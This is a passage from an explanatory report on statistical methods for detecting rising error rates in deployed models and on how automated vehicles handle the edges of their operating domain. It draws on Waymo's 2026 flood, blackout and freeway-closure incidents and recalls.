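In medicine or with language models, the natural unit is a decision instead of a mile. Suppose a model's approved error rate is 10% and a hospital wants to detect a rise to 20%. The gambler's wealth now doubles with each error and falls to 8/9 of its value with each correct decision. At a 10% error rate the game is fair, since 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1. At 20%, the wealth reaches 20 after about 70 decisions on average.

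*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma et al., 2025) generalizes this game to any loss between 0 and 1. If z is the loss on a decision and ε is the permitted average loss, each decision multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ(z − ε), where the bet λ may depend only on earlier results. If an alarm is raised when the wealth reaches 1/δ, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ, whatever kind of shift occurs. However, the method needs the correct answer after every decision.

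Nobody knows the model's original error rate exactly, so Podkopaev and Ramdas calculate an upper bound on it from a labelled test set. They then keep updating a lower bound on the error rate in use, with a method that stays valid however often one checks. They raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance. The chances that each bound is wrong add up to δ, the limit on the probability of a false alarm. The losses must be bounded and the cases independent, but the data may drift in any way, and labels may arrive late or for only some cases.

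Experiments show why it helps to track errors instead of unfamiliar inputs. A network trained on clean handwritten digits was tested on digits that were blurred, shifted or crossed by a zigzag line. Only shifting consistently raised the error rate beyond the tolerance of 10 percentage points, although a person would judge it the least harmful change.

When conditions drift, however, their test tracks the average since monitoring began, so a long good record can hide a recent decline. If a model gets 5% of its first 10,000 decisions wrong and 15% after that, the running average takes another 10,000 decisions to reach 10%. Other methods are also slow to detect small declines. In *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, Shekhar and Ramdas (2023) show that their method's expected detection delay varies inversely with the size of the increase in risk.

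### Conformal test martingales

A conformal test martingale tests for any change in the data, whether or not it causes errors. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) explain the method in *WATCH*. Each new case gets a score for how strange it is, and the monitor calculates the share of cases so far that were at least as strange. If the data are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the cases is equally likely, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An imaginary gambler bets that the shares are not spread evenly. As long as the data remain exchangeable, the chance that the gambler's wealth ever grows by a factor of c is at most 1/c.

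*Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) proposes the method for deciding when to retrain a model. In one of its experiments, the wealth began to rise sharply soon after the data changed and reached about 10⁷⁰. Even such a strong signal doesn't show that the change matters. If a hospital starts seeing more young adults, whose risk of sepsis is low and easy to predict, the martingale may raise an alarm even though the model works as well as ever. Prinster and colleagues therefore reweight the earlier cases to adapt to mild shifts in the inputs. Their version is designed to raise an alarm only when the inputs move too far from the old data or when the right answers change. A second martingale that uses only the inputs helps distinguish these two causes.

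Exchangeability is also a strong assumption. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, used a martingale to decide when a forecasting system should adapt to drift. If the assumption held, about 7 of the 135 runs on real data should have raised a false alarm at the 5% level, but all 135 raised alarms. The same code raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs on artificial exchangeable data, so the code did not cause the alarms. Consecutive forecasts shared 95 of their 96 time steps, which is enough to make neighbouring scores similar.

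Each alarm also triggered a correction that could destabilize the forecasts. At one point in the weather data, the forecasting error was about 12 times what it would have been without the monitor. Driving records are similarly dependent on one another, since a storm affects thousands of consecutive trips. Before relying on a stated false-alarm limit, a company should run the monitor on old records from a period it believes was stable and count the alarms.

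### Few labels and late labels

Many companies learn the correct answer in only a small share of cases. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, let a second model label the rest. In its simplest form, their estimate is

estimated error = (average error according to the machine labels) + (average of true error minus machine-labelled error, on cases with true labels).

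The second term corrects the second model's bias, so the estimate is right on average even if that model is poor. Bad machine labels make the monitor slower, but its false-alarm limit still holds. The method assumes that the cases with true labels are a random sample, so the correction will be wrong if doctors check only the patients who worry them.

With one true label for every 15 machine labels, the monitor raised its alarms somewhat earlier than one that used only the true labels. In an image test, the error rate crossed the permitted level at step 600. The monitor using both kinds of label raised its alarm at about step 760, and the one using only true labels at about step 800. A monitor with no true labels never raised an alarm during the test. In a test on a language model's answers, the error rate crossed the permitted level at step 280, and the first two monitors raised their alarms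 at about steps 500 and 530, respectively. These experiments allowed a total false-alarm chance of 25%, and a stricter limit would delay all the alarms.

Late labels are harmless if the delay has nothing to do with the outcome. Dubey and Huo (2026) prove this for a single fixed system in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, provided the gambler fixes each bet before the next batch of labels arrives. In simulations with seven patterns of delay, the false alarm rate stayed near 2%, below the limit of 5%. But outcomes often affect the delay. If a hospital learns of deaths at once but confirms recoveries only after 30 days, the first labels to arrive are mostly deaths, and the monitor may raise a false alarm. If crash reports take weeks while uneventful trips are logged the same evening, the fleet will look safer than it is.

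Dubey and Huo's main result concerns systems whose owners keep replacing the model. Their monitor runs a single wealth process through all the replacements. For each new version, the owner must calculate an upper bound on the error rate from fresh labelled data, and each calculation uses up part of a fixed error budget. The total chance of a false alarm is at most the sum of that budget and the monitor's own error budget, however many versions follow. In tests on multiple-choice questions with that sum set to 5%, the monitor raised an alarm within 5,000 questions in all 210 runs with a harmful shift, and in none of the 222 runs with a harmless shift or no shift.

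They also compared their monitor with a conformal martingale on shifts that changed the scores but caused no extra errors. The martingale raised an alarm in up to 97% of the runs, and the monitor in 0.3%. Two classical detectors, including CUSUM, raised false alarms in 19% to 27% of runs over 20,000 questions, with thresholds that had been tuned for 5,000.

| Method | Data needed | Main assumptions | False-alarm guarantee |
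|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio for counts | Events and miles | Independent events, a known approved rate | At most 1/20 ever, at threshold 20 |
| Podkopaev and Ramdas | A labelled test set and some labels in use, possibly late | Bounded loss, independent cases | At most δ ever, while the running average stays within tolerance |
| Timans and colleagues | A label after every decision | Bounded loss | At most δ ever, while the expected loss stays within the limit |
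| Conformal test martingale | A strangeness score for each case | None beyond exchangeability, which it tests | At most 1/c ever at threshold c, while the data are exchangeable |
| Zhang and colleagues | A few true labels and many machine labels | Bounded loss, true labels from a random sample | At most δ ever, while the running average stays within tolerance |
| Dubey and Huo | Labels in use and fresh labelled data for each version | Fresh data that represent the version's actual use | At most the sum of two budgets, across all versions |

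None of these guarantees limits the chance of missing a real increase in risk. The absence of an alarm is informative only if the company has also calculated how large an increase the monitor would probably have detected by then.

### Substitutes for rare harms

Because deaths are rare, companies look for more common events that rise and fall with them. Suppose near misses are 1,000 times as frequent as deaths and always lead to deaths in the same proportion. If both rates doubled, companies could detect the change from near misses after about 780,000 miles, instead of the 780 million they would need if they counted deaths.

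Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026) write in *From Lagging to Leading* that a valid substitute should have causes similar to those of the harm, and that the two should be strongly correlated in frequency. They tested hard braking, using data from phones connected to human-driven cars. Hard braking appeared on 18 times as many road segments as crashes did, and segments with more of it also had more crashes. One stretch of California freeway where two busy ramps meet had more than 80 crashes in ten years, and its rate of hard braking was over 70 times the state's freeway average.

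The link between hard braking and crashes was much stronger in Virginia than in California. The coefficient relating crashes to the logarithm of the hard-braking rate was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. Assuming natural logarithms, a road with twice as much hard braking has about 17% more crashes in Virginia and about 1% more in California. The study compares different roads rather than following changes over time, using braking data from recent months and crash data from the preceding ten years. It therefore shows which roads are dangerous, but does not show that a fleet whose hard braking increases this month will crash more next month.

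Near misses have a similar weakness. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) concludes that they are reliable for ranking the severity of situations but not for measuring absolute risk. Many encounters in which two vehicles come within 1.5 seconds of colliding end safely, and how closely near misses correlate with crashes depends on the setting and on the threshold researchers choose.

Robotaxi fleets generate many requests for remote assistance, but the number depends heavily on the company's own settings. An update that makes the software request help less often lowers the count without making the car safer. The count also misses cases where the car drives into a hazard, such as a flood, without requesting help.

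The main objection to all these substitutes is that their link to harm may change. The death rate is the rate of near misses multiplied by the share that end in death. A software update might make cars smoother in ordinary traffic but slower to react at high speed, which would reduce the rate of near misses but raise the share that end in death. Deaths could then increase even though the fleet looked safer.

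UL 4600's approach is to keep comparing predictions from leading indicators with later results from lagging ones, and to recalibrate. This is too slow for deaths. If near misses stay constant but the share that end in death doubles, only counting deaths will reveal it, which again takes about 780 million miles. Recalibration works better in small steps, such as checking near misses against minor collisions and minor collisions against injuries, although the last step to deaths remains slow.

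Ratiu and colleagues propose a quicker check, which they call a meta-SPI, that triggers when a serious loss occurs although no lower-level indicator had been breached. A single such loss shows that the indicators have a gap, but not how much the risk has risen.

A company can also test the substitute directly. *Who Drifted* describes a way to do this for AI judges, whose standards can drift while they grade another model, by checking the judge on a separate stream of reference cases. A driving company could stage the same near misses after each update and see whether its counters still register them. This would catch a broken counter, but not a change in how often near misses turn deadly.

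The objection is therefore strong against using substitutes as proof of safety but weaker against using them as warnings. If hard braking doubles after an update, the company can slow the cars down or close some roads while it investigates, and it loses little if the alarm was false. A steady count of hard braking does not justify opening new roads, because the death rate could have changed without changing that count.

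## What a system does when it reaches the edge of its domain

A company that spots a rising failure rate in its fleet records has days or weeks to respond. A car that meets a flooded street has seconds, so its designers have to choose the response in advance. They have five main options, listed here from the mildest to the most drastic:

| Response | Example | What has to go right |
|---|---|---|
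| Avoid the exit | Route around low-lying streets, or cancel trips before a storm | The forecast or map is correct |
| Restrict behaviour | Drive more slowly in rain | The slower car is safe in those conditions |
| Hand over to a driver | Sound an alarm and give the driver ten seconds | The driver is awake and ready |
| Ask remote staff | Send the camera view to an agent, who confirms that the road is clear | The network works and an agent is free |
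| Reach a minimal risk condition | Pull over, or stop in the lane | A stopped car is safe there |

A robotaxi has nobody at the wheel, so if slowing down is not enough, it has to rely on remote staff or stop.

Every response except avoidance depends on the car detecting a problem. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) works through a safety argument for automated trucks that drive between freight hubs on motorways and slip roads, and whose domain excludes heavy snowfall. The main claim is that a truck causes no unreasonable risk when it leaves its domain. This rests on two narrower claims, that the truck classifies the conditions correctly and that it detects when they put it outside its domain. A truck could measure the snowfall accurately and still drive on because its software does not treat that much snow as a reason to stop.

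### Four ways to stay inside

Gyllenhammar, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation*, argue that a safety case is incomplete until it shows that the system will not leave its domain. They offer four generic strategies, which differ mainly in when they take effect. For the imaginary city shuttle, they might work like this:

1. **When the company designs the service.** If the shuttle serves only a district without lifting bridges, it will never meet one.
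2. **When it accepts a trip.** The company turns down a ride if the forecast shows heavy rain before the shuttle would arrive.
3. **At places and times fixed in advance.** The shuttle turns back before the edge of its map, or before the street lamps go out at 1 a.m.
4. **When the vehicle measures a change.** The shuttle pulls over when its rain sensor reaches a limit.

The designers can pick a strategy for a whole use case, such as an evening service in one district, instead of for each condition. They should use measurement only where the other strategies won't work, because the shuttle may have no warning of a cloudburst, whereas it has as much warning as it needs of the edge of a map.

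### How much warning a fallback needs

Suppose the first sign of a coming exit reaches the car W seconds before the exit itself. The car needs t_d seconds to recognize the sign and t_f seconds to complete its fallback. It finishes in time only if

W > t_d + t_f.

If the hazard is at a fixed place, these times can be multiplied by the car's speed to get distances. The table is based on one second for detection, ten seconds for a driver to respond, and then braking at 4 m/s², which is firm but well short of an emergency stop.

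| Speed | Distance covered in a ten-second handover | Braking distance | Total with handover | Total if the car stops at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 mph | 179 m | 40 m | 237 m | 58 m |
| 65 mph | 291 m | 106 m | 425 m | 135 m |
| 81 mph (130 km/h) | 361 m | 163 m | 560 m | 199 m |

A car whose sensors can recognize standing water at 150 metres can stop from 65 mph with a little room to spare. But it can't first give the driver ten seconds to take over, because it would reach the water in about five. A ten-second handover at that speed needs earlier warning from a map, a forecast or another car.

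UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, applies the same condition to cars that keep themselves in a motorway lane while the driver does something else. If the end of the domain is foreseeable, for example at a motorway exit, the car must prompt the driver to take over early enough that it could still stop by itself before that point. If something unexpected happens, it must prompt the driver as soon as it detects the problem. If the driver does not respond, the car starts to stop by itself, but no sooner than ten seconds after the prompt began, unless the car or the system has failed severely. It is meant to brake no harder than 4 m/s². The car must also keep checking that the driver is in the seat and available.

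Ten seconds is enough for most drivers but not all. In a 2017 simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton, 26 people needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take back control when nothing was urgent. They were slower and varied more when they had been reading a magazine. In a 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers who had five seconds' warning of an obstacle reacted sooner but generally worse than drivers who had seven. A 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues also found faster takeovers in urgent situations and slower ones when drivers held a phone or another device.

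Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers needed around 40 seconds to steer steadily again after taking back control. A regulator that judges handovers by the average reaction time will underestimate the risk, because that figure leaves out the period of unsteady steering and hides the slow drivers, who are the most likely to crash. Simulator studies may also make drivers look safer than they are on the road, since participants know they are being watched and have not had months to grow complacent about the system.

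### When there is no warning

If a cloudburst starts directly over the car, W is zero and no fallback can finish in time. The car then has to drive safely outside its domain until the fallback is complete. Designers can provide for this only by setting the domain's limits well inside the conditions the car can physically handle.

Slowing down is often enough, though it takes time as well. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Implications of transitioning through ODDs* describes a car that keeps a safe distance on a dry motorway until rain makes the same distance too short. If both cars are travelling at speed v and the front one brakes suddenly, the car behind needs a gap of

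v × t + v²/(2a) − v²/(2b),

where t is its reaction time, a its own braking and b that of the car in front. Suppose both drive at 100 km/h, 50 metres apart, which is the usual German rule of half the speedometer reading. With a one-second reaction and braking of 8 m/s² for both, the necessary gap is 28 metres. If rain cuts the rear car's braking to 5 m/s² while the front car has better tyres and can still manage 8, the necessary gap becomes 57 metres.

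The rear car can make its 50-metre gap safe again by slowing by about 4 km/h, which takes half a second of gentle braking. On snow, with braking of 3 m/s², it would have to slow by more than 20 km/h, and the danger would last longer. Fraunhofer IKS proposes two limits: the minimum braking the car must still be capable of, and the maximum time it may take to become safe again. If the car is within both limits, it can carry on. Otherwise it must begin a minimal-risk manoeuvre.

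### Why one threshold is not enough

The shuttle's domain excludes rain of 2.5 mm/h or more, averaged over one minute. Suppose a storm strengthens by 0.5 mm/h every minute and the shuttle needs a minute to find a place and park. A one-minute average lags steadily rising rain by half a minute, so the actual rain is already 0.25 mm/h above the gauge reading when the shuttle starts to pull over. It rises another 0.5 mm/h before the shuttle is parked, so the shuttle has to start pulling over at a reading of 1.75 mm/h.

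Now suppose the readings in successive minutes are 1.5, 1.9, 1.6, 1.8, 1.7, 1.9, 1.4, 1.1 and 0.9. A shuttle with a single threshold at 1.75 would try to pull over and rejoin the traffic three times in nine minutes. Each manoeuvre carries some risk, and in a car with a driver each would be another handover.

The standard fix is to use separate thresholds for leaving and returning, as a home thermostat does. Engineers call this hysteresis. If the shuttle stops at 1.75 but sets off again only below 1.0, it stops once, in the second minute, and resumes in the ninth. The gap between the thresholds should be wider than the ordinary jitter in the readings. A wide gap keeps the shuttle parked in some rain it could handle, but it doesn't weaken the safety margin, since both thresholds are below the certified limit.

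### Water on the road

On April 20, a Waymo car detected flooding ahead but responded too mildly. It only slowed down, which is sensible for a puddle but not for deep water. The empty car entered a flooded lane in San Antonio and the water swept it into a creek, according to Claims Journal (2026). A car at 40 mph needs about 58 metres to detect water and stop, but Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA doesn't give the distance at which the car detected the flood, and the field for the cause is blank.

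As an interim remedy, Waymo began to exclude places and times in advance instead of relying on measurement alone, to use the terms of Gyllenhammar and colleagues. It told Traffic Technology Today that it was refining its operations during intense rain and limiting access to areas where flash floods might occur. It was also working on more software safeguards, which would have to improve how a car responds when it still encounters water.

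The storm in Atlanta a month later showed the weakness of avoidance. More than 2 inches of rain fell during the evening rush hour, and the official advisory came too late. AJC reported that one of its videographers, Rachael Knudsen, spent two and a half hours on a trip that normally takes 20 minutes. Her Waymo got stuck three times, first when it tried to pull over for safety into a flooded church car park. The place where a car pulls over therefore needs the same checks as the road. Car parks and kerbside lanes are often lower than the middle of the street, so a rule that always sends the car to the side will sometimes send it into deeper water.

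Waymo then halted service in five cities while it worked on further software updates. The final remedy was still under development on May 11, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). The cars still had serious trouble with water by November, whatever software they were running.

On the morning of November 18, 2026, heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco. Waymo said it had tracked the storm in advance and reduced its fleet, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Several cars stalled anyway. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes one that stopped on Oak Street at about 10:20, in front of water spouting from manholes. Two lanes had flooded, and the car blocked one of the few that other drivers could still use. Waymo paused the service at around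 11 a.m.

The two cars made opposite mistakes. In April the car drove into water it should have avoided, and in November a car stopped in what a bystander called the shallowest of the flooded lanes. (The recall concerned faster roads, so the remedy may not have caused the stop on Oak Street.) One would expect both mistakes from a system that cannot judge depth. A more cautious setting would prevent some drives into dangerous water but cause more unnecessary stops. To reduce both, the car needs better information, such as readings from a depth gauge in a flood-prone underpass or the sight of other cars driving through safely.

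One rider reported that his car pulled over about ten times in an hour and a half because of flooded streets, and that he could no longer reach support. This resembles the flickering rain gauge, but separate thresholds for each street would not have helped, because the car stopped for a new puddle each time. The company would need a rule for the whole trip or the whole city. For example, after two or three stops, the car could take the rider to the nearest dry place and end the trip there.

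The fire department rescued two people from stranded cars that morning, so human drivers apparently misjudged the water too. But each of them decided separately. If one version of the software misjudges a certain kind of flooded street, every car in the fleet that comes to such a street may make the same mistake.

St. Clair (2026), in *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*, reported that Waymo would stop its San Francisco service before the next storm, which was expected to bring heavy rain and unusually high tides. The pause began at 4 a.m. on November 23 and had no end date, according to Barmann (2026), in *Monday Morning Headlines*. Pausing service reliably keeps the cars from leaving their operating domain, but it also removes the service on a day when many people would rather not walk. If some of them drive themselves instead, the total risk on the roads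 may not fall.

### When hundreds of cars need help at once

On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, so the condition was inside the domain. A car that is unsure may still ask a remote agent to confirm that it can proceed, and it waits at the junction until someone answers. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that remote agents usually answer promptly.

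In that filing, Waymo counted 829 of its cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The first signals failed at about noon, and Waymo noticed no particular difficulty for several hours. At about 5 p.m. the requests began to rise far above their usual number, and answers slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. By the end of the evening the cars had made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which they apparently could not proceed without help. More than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself, and staff or emergency crews had to retrieve the rest. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

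A simple model shows why the trouble came so suddenly. It has 800 cars and 20 remote agents, who each need a minute per request and can therefore answer 1,200 an hour together. On a normal day each car sends one request every two hours, or 400 an hour in total, and hardly any car has to wait. In a blackout each moving car sends two an hour, which is 1,600 in total at first, and a queue forms. Cars in the queue stand still and send no new requests, so the queue stops growing when 200 cars are waiting and 600 are still moving. Each queued car then waits about ten minutes.

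If the company doubles the fleet without hiring more agents, the agents can still keep only 600 cars moving. The other 1,000, five times as many as before, stand still for about 50 minutes each. Halving the original fleet to 400 would have prevented the queue, so withdrawing cars early can be worthwhile even if the forecast is uncertain. The average response time on normal days doesn't reveal this risk, because response times stay the same until the agents fall behind.

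*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account. The agency identified 42 incidents involving automated cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One Waymo held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. The overload also affected the people trying to clear the cars. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold.

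The two accounts differ in places. Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders had moved a car by hand, while the city documented at least four. Firefighters also had to move a Waymo at the burning substation soon after 2:20 p.m., well before the surge in requests. Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service, so ending new trips evidently does little for cars already stuck. The city warns that its records are incomplete and that the cars' effects are hard to separate from the blackout's.

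Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out so that cars there need fewer confirmations. This should shorten the queue, but each omitted check was there for a reason. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If these were 7,000 independent trials without a failure, they would support an upper bound of about 1 in 2,300 on the failure rate. But the crossings all happened in one city on one day, and remote agents had approved some of them, so they are weaker evidence about cars that cross without asking.

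More agents would help in a blackout like this one, but an earthquake could bring down the mobile network along with the power, and then cars could not reach an agent. Waymo started recalling cars at about 3 p.m. on December 20 because its own depots had lost power. The last fallback must therefore work without a connection, and preferably without a depot to return to.

### Is a stopped car safe?

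Stopping can be more dangerous than driving on, even though engineers usually treat it as the safe default because a stationary car can't run into anyone. Other vehicles can hit the stopped car, and the risk grows with every minute it stays there. Suppose that driving on to a side street carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a crash, and that standing in a fast lane carries a 1 in 10,000 chance per minute of an equally serious one. Stopping is then more dangerous after six seconds. On a quiet street, where the chance might be 1 in 10 million per minute, the car could stand for 100 minutes before the risks were equal.

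This comparison leaves out harm to people who never come near the car, such as a patient waiting for an ambulance. It also treats each car separately. Other drivers can steer around one car stopped at a junction, but 200 stopped cars may block the routes needed to remove them. Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, called the December jams an "operational management failure". "If you have thousands of robotaxis that stop, you have a problem," he said in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*.

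In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that SAE should tighten its definition of a minimal risk condition by adding a minimum standard that a stop must meet to count as one. He contrasts a car that keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for remote help with one that simply pauses. Under that stricter definition, a car standing in a junction until an agent answers would probably still be carrying out its fallback, and the time t_f would still be running. The timing condition would then have to include the wait for an agent on the worst day, which may be most of an hour.

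A good argument against making the rule too strict is that a car that has lost its sensors can't judge whether a side street is clear, so forcing it to keep moving could be much worse than letting it block a lane. Regulation 157 lets a car stop in its lane for this reason. A reasonable rule would require the car to leave traffic whenever it can do so safely, and require the company to remove it quickly when it can't. Emergency crews currently do too much of the work of removing cars, as the city and Waymo agreed at a public hearing summarized by SFCTA, the county transportation authority.

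San Francisco wants regulators to require emergency plans that scale with a company's fleet, and to have companies rehearse them with city agencies. Waymo told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that the commission's rulemaking needed to address. The city has the better case. Like the share of miles driven in heavy rain, the number of cars that can stop at once without overwhelming the remote staff is an assumption behind the approval. A company that doubles its fleet can invalidate that assumption without changing its software or driving on new streets.

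## Waymo's freeway driving in 2026: permitted, repaired and withdrawn

Waymo restricted its cars' freeway driving three times in 2026. Twice it made changes and let the cars back onto freeways, and both times some of them drove into closed lanes again. Outsiders can seldom check whether revalidation has worked, but in this case the recall filings describe the repairs and the later incidents show how well they worked.

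Waymo's cars had driven on California highways for years before the public could ride on them, according to a company spokesperson quoted in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Public freeway rides began in November 2025 in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles, Fox News reported. The operating domain that the California DMV approved that month included freeways. Waymo later added Miami and Austin to its freeway areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

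### Closed ramps and coned lanes

On April 11, 2026, a Waymo in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign and into a freeway construction zone. Waymo cars entered such zones five more times on April 19. Road crews had planned all these closures, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed in June and amended in July. A list of scheduled closures might therefore have kept the cars away without any change to the driving software.

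Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the events on April 20, the day of the flood incident. It restricted freeway driving until the company had "operational mitigations" in place, including better awareness of closures. The filing doesn't say where the restrictions applied, when they ended or how Waymo checked that the mitigations worked.

A different kind of failure followed on May 18, when seven cars on Bay Area freeways drove between the cones that separated their lane from one under construction. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of them, told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" as it reached a point where the lanes were merging. On May 19, the committee restricted freeway driving again, this time until Waymo had found and fixed the root causes.

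Waymo's Safety Board asked for more information on June 1 and decided on a recall on June 8. The recall covered 3,871 fifth-generation driving systems, the only ones then capable of driverless freeway trips. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) confirms that the interim remedy was a smaller operating domain, as in the flood recall.

### Two possible faults

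In its filing, Waymo attributes the defect to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognize the construction zone, two faults that need different repairs.

Suppose the software gives every possible path a cost and picks the cheapest. A truck is merging from the right, so staying in the lane costs 5. Moving left between the cones costs 3, so the car moves left. If the engineers raise the cost of entering a closed lane to 30, the car will stay where it is and brake. But if the software does not recognize the cones as a closure, it never applies that cost, and the path to the left looks free. (Waymo has not explained its planner in this detail, and a real one is far more complicated.)

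Raising the penalty for entering a closed lane could also cause collisions, because in a few emergencies an empty closed lane is the best place to go. Tests of the repair therefore have to cover other freeway hazards as well as construction zones.

The filing does not give the number of entries caused by each fault, and its cause field is blank. It also mentions "other events" that the committee considered but does not describe them, so the full count may be higher than the thirteen entries in April and May.

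### The June repair

Waymo began installing new software on June 16, began to resume freeway driving on June 25, and had updated every driverless car by June 29. The new software was meant to recognize construction zones better and give them higher priority. It also slowed the car when the car might already be in a construction zone, and improved the car's response to emergency vehicles there. Slowing down is a sensible addition because it limits the harm if the software misses a zone at first.

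Waymo made two changes outside the driving software. It improved how its operations identify planned construction zones, though it is unclear from the filing whether that meant new map data, different routes or something else. It also let remote staff do more to help a car that had entered a zone. Waymo then put freeways back into the domain.

The public learned little about whether the repair worked. In the version of the filing that NHTSA received on June 17, Waymo promised software improvements and new protocols in general terms. It gave a fuller description on July 2, a week after freeway driving had begun to resume. Neither version includes test results, such as how many closures the new software had encountered and how many it had entered. Waymo may well have tested the software thoroughly, but outsiders cannot judge that from a list of intended improvements.

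Waymo brought freeway driving back in stages. On July 29, *Waymos Are Starting To Run On Freeways Again* (Holt, 2026) reported on the restart. On July 30, the Bay Area was still a few days from getting its freeway service back, according to *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026). The first cars had returned to freeways five weeks earlier.

### Eleven more entries

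*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports, from the second recall, that Waymo's cars had eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6. On November 6 the company updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the filing as quoted by Wilkins. Read literally, this means the cars would encounter closed lanes less often but would not behave differently when they did.

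Three days later, on November 9, three more cars drove into lanes that cones marked as closed. That date comes from the recall filing and fits KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, which on November 17 placed the entries in the previous week. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates them to November 5, which would put them before the update.

These entries are weaker evidence about the update's effect than they seem. Eight incidents in 37 days is about one every four and a half days. If incidents occur independently and the update changed nothing, there is a 48% chance of at least one in the next three days. If the update halved the rate, the chance is still 28%. These figures count the three cars as one incident because they entered the same closure. The update may have helped somewhat, but it clearly did not solve the problem.

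The day after those entries, another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and briefly drove on the shoulder. On November 11 the DMV added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permit. *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the restriction covers both driverless testing and passenger service statewide. It became public on November 17, and Waymo said it had also paused freeway service in its other markets to evaluate the cars' performance. Waymo continues to test on freeways with trained specialists in the cars.

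Waymo filed the second recall on November 19. Rivers reports that it covered 4,488 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation systems, and Wilkins reports more than 4,400. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a single report of 3,871. That number is the same as the June recall's and was probably copied from it, so the larger figure is almost certainly right. As of November 30, Waymo still had no final remedy, and its cars were off the freeways.

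| Response | What changed | Evidence made public | Next reported entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| April restrictions and mitigations | Domain, then operations | No test results | May 18 |
| May restriction and June repair | Domain, then software, operations and remote assistance | A list of improvements, no test results | October 1 or later |
| November 6 update | Software | Its purpose, no test results | November 9 |
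| November ban and national pause | Domain | None needed while driverless cars stay off freeways | None reported by November 30 |

### Was the domain too wide?

In one sense the permitted domain was plainly too broad, because it included freeways with construction, which the cars could not handle reliably. It is less clear where anyone could have drawn a better boundary.

A domain of "freeways without closed lanes" would depend, like the shuttle's limit on puddle depth, on something that the vehicle cannot reliably detect. Waymo could exclude closures that it knows about in advance, which might have prevented the Phoenix entries. That would not help when a crew moves its cones, a closure starts early or the police slow traffic without notice.

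The remaining option is to exclude freeways from the domain, as Waymo and the DMV both eventually did. This works, but it gives up a lot of driving that the cars can presumably do well. It also sends passengers who would have used the freeway onto other roads, which have their own risks. A permanent exclusion would make sense only if Waymo could not fix how its cars recognize closures, and nobody has shown that it can't.

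### Was the repair tested too narrowly?

This explanation fits the sequence best. The April measures dealt with closures, especially planned ones, while in the May entries, cars already on the freeway drove between cones. A reader could easily conclude that each repair covered only the failure before it.

The autumn entries are worse news than that. In at least three cases, cars again drove into lanes closed with cones, which the June repair was meant to prevent. According to a phrase Wilkins quotes, the second recall concerns "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, with no mention of other freeway hazards. The June software may have corrected the priorities and left gaps in recognition, but a few quoted words are weak evidence for that.

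Closures vary in their markers (cones, barrels or barriers), time of day, road wetness, traffic and police presence. A team that builds its repair from recordings of the May entries and tests it on similar scenes will get good results but learn little about how the repair handles other combinations of these conditions. Whether Waymo did this is unknown.

The cars also changed between the two recalls. The June filing covered only fifth-generation systems, because no others could drive on freeways without a human. The November recall also covers the sixth generation, so those cars had apparently gained freeway driving. Tests of the repair on the older sensors and computers would be only partial evidence that it works on the newer ones.

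The school bus violations may be a similar case. In November NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether an update from late 2025 had failed to stop Waymos from passing stopped school buses. Most of the violations came after the company said it had deployed the update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Both cases are worrying, but they do not show how often Waymo's repairs fail, because repairs that work attract no inquiries.

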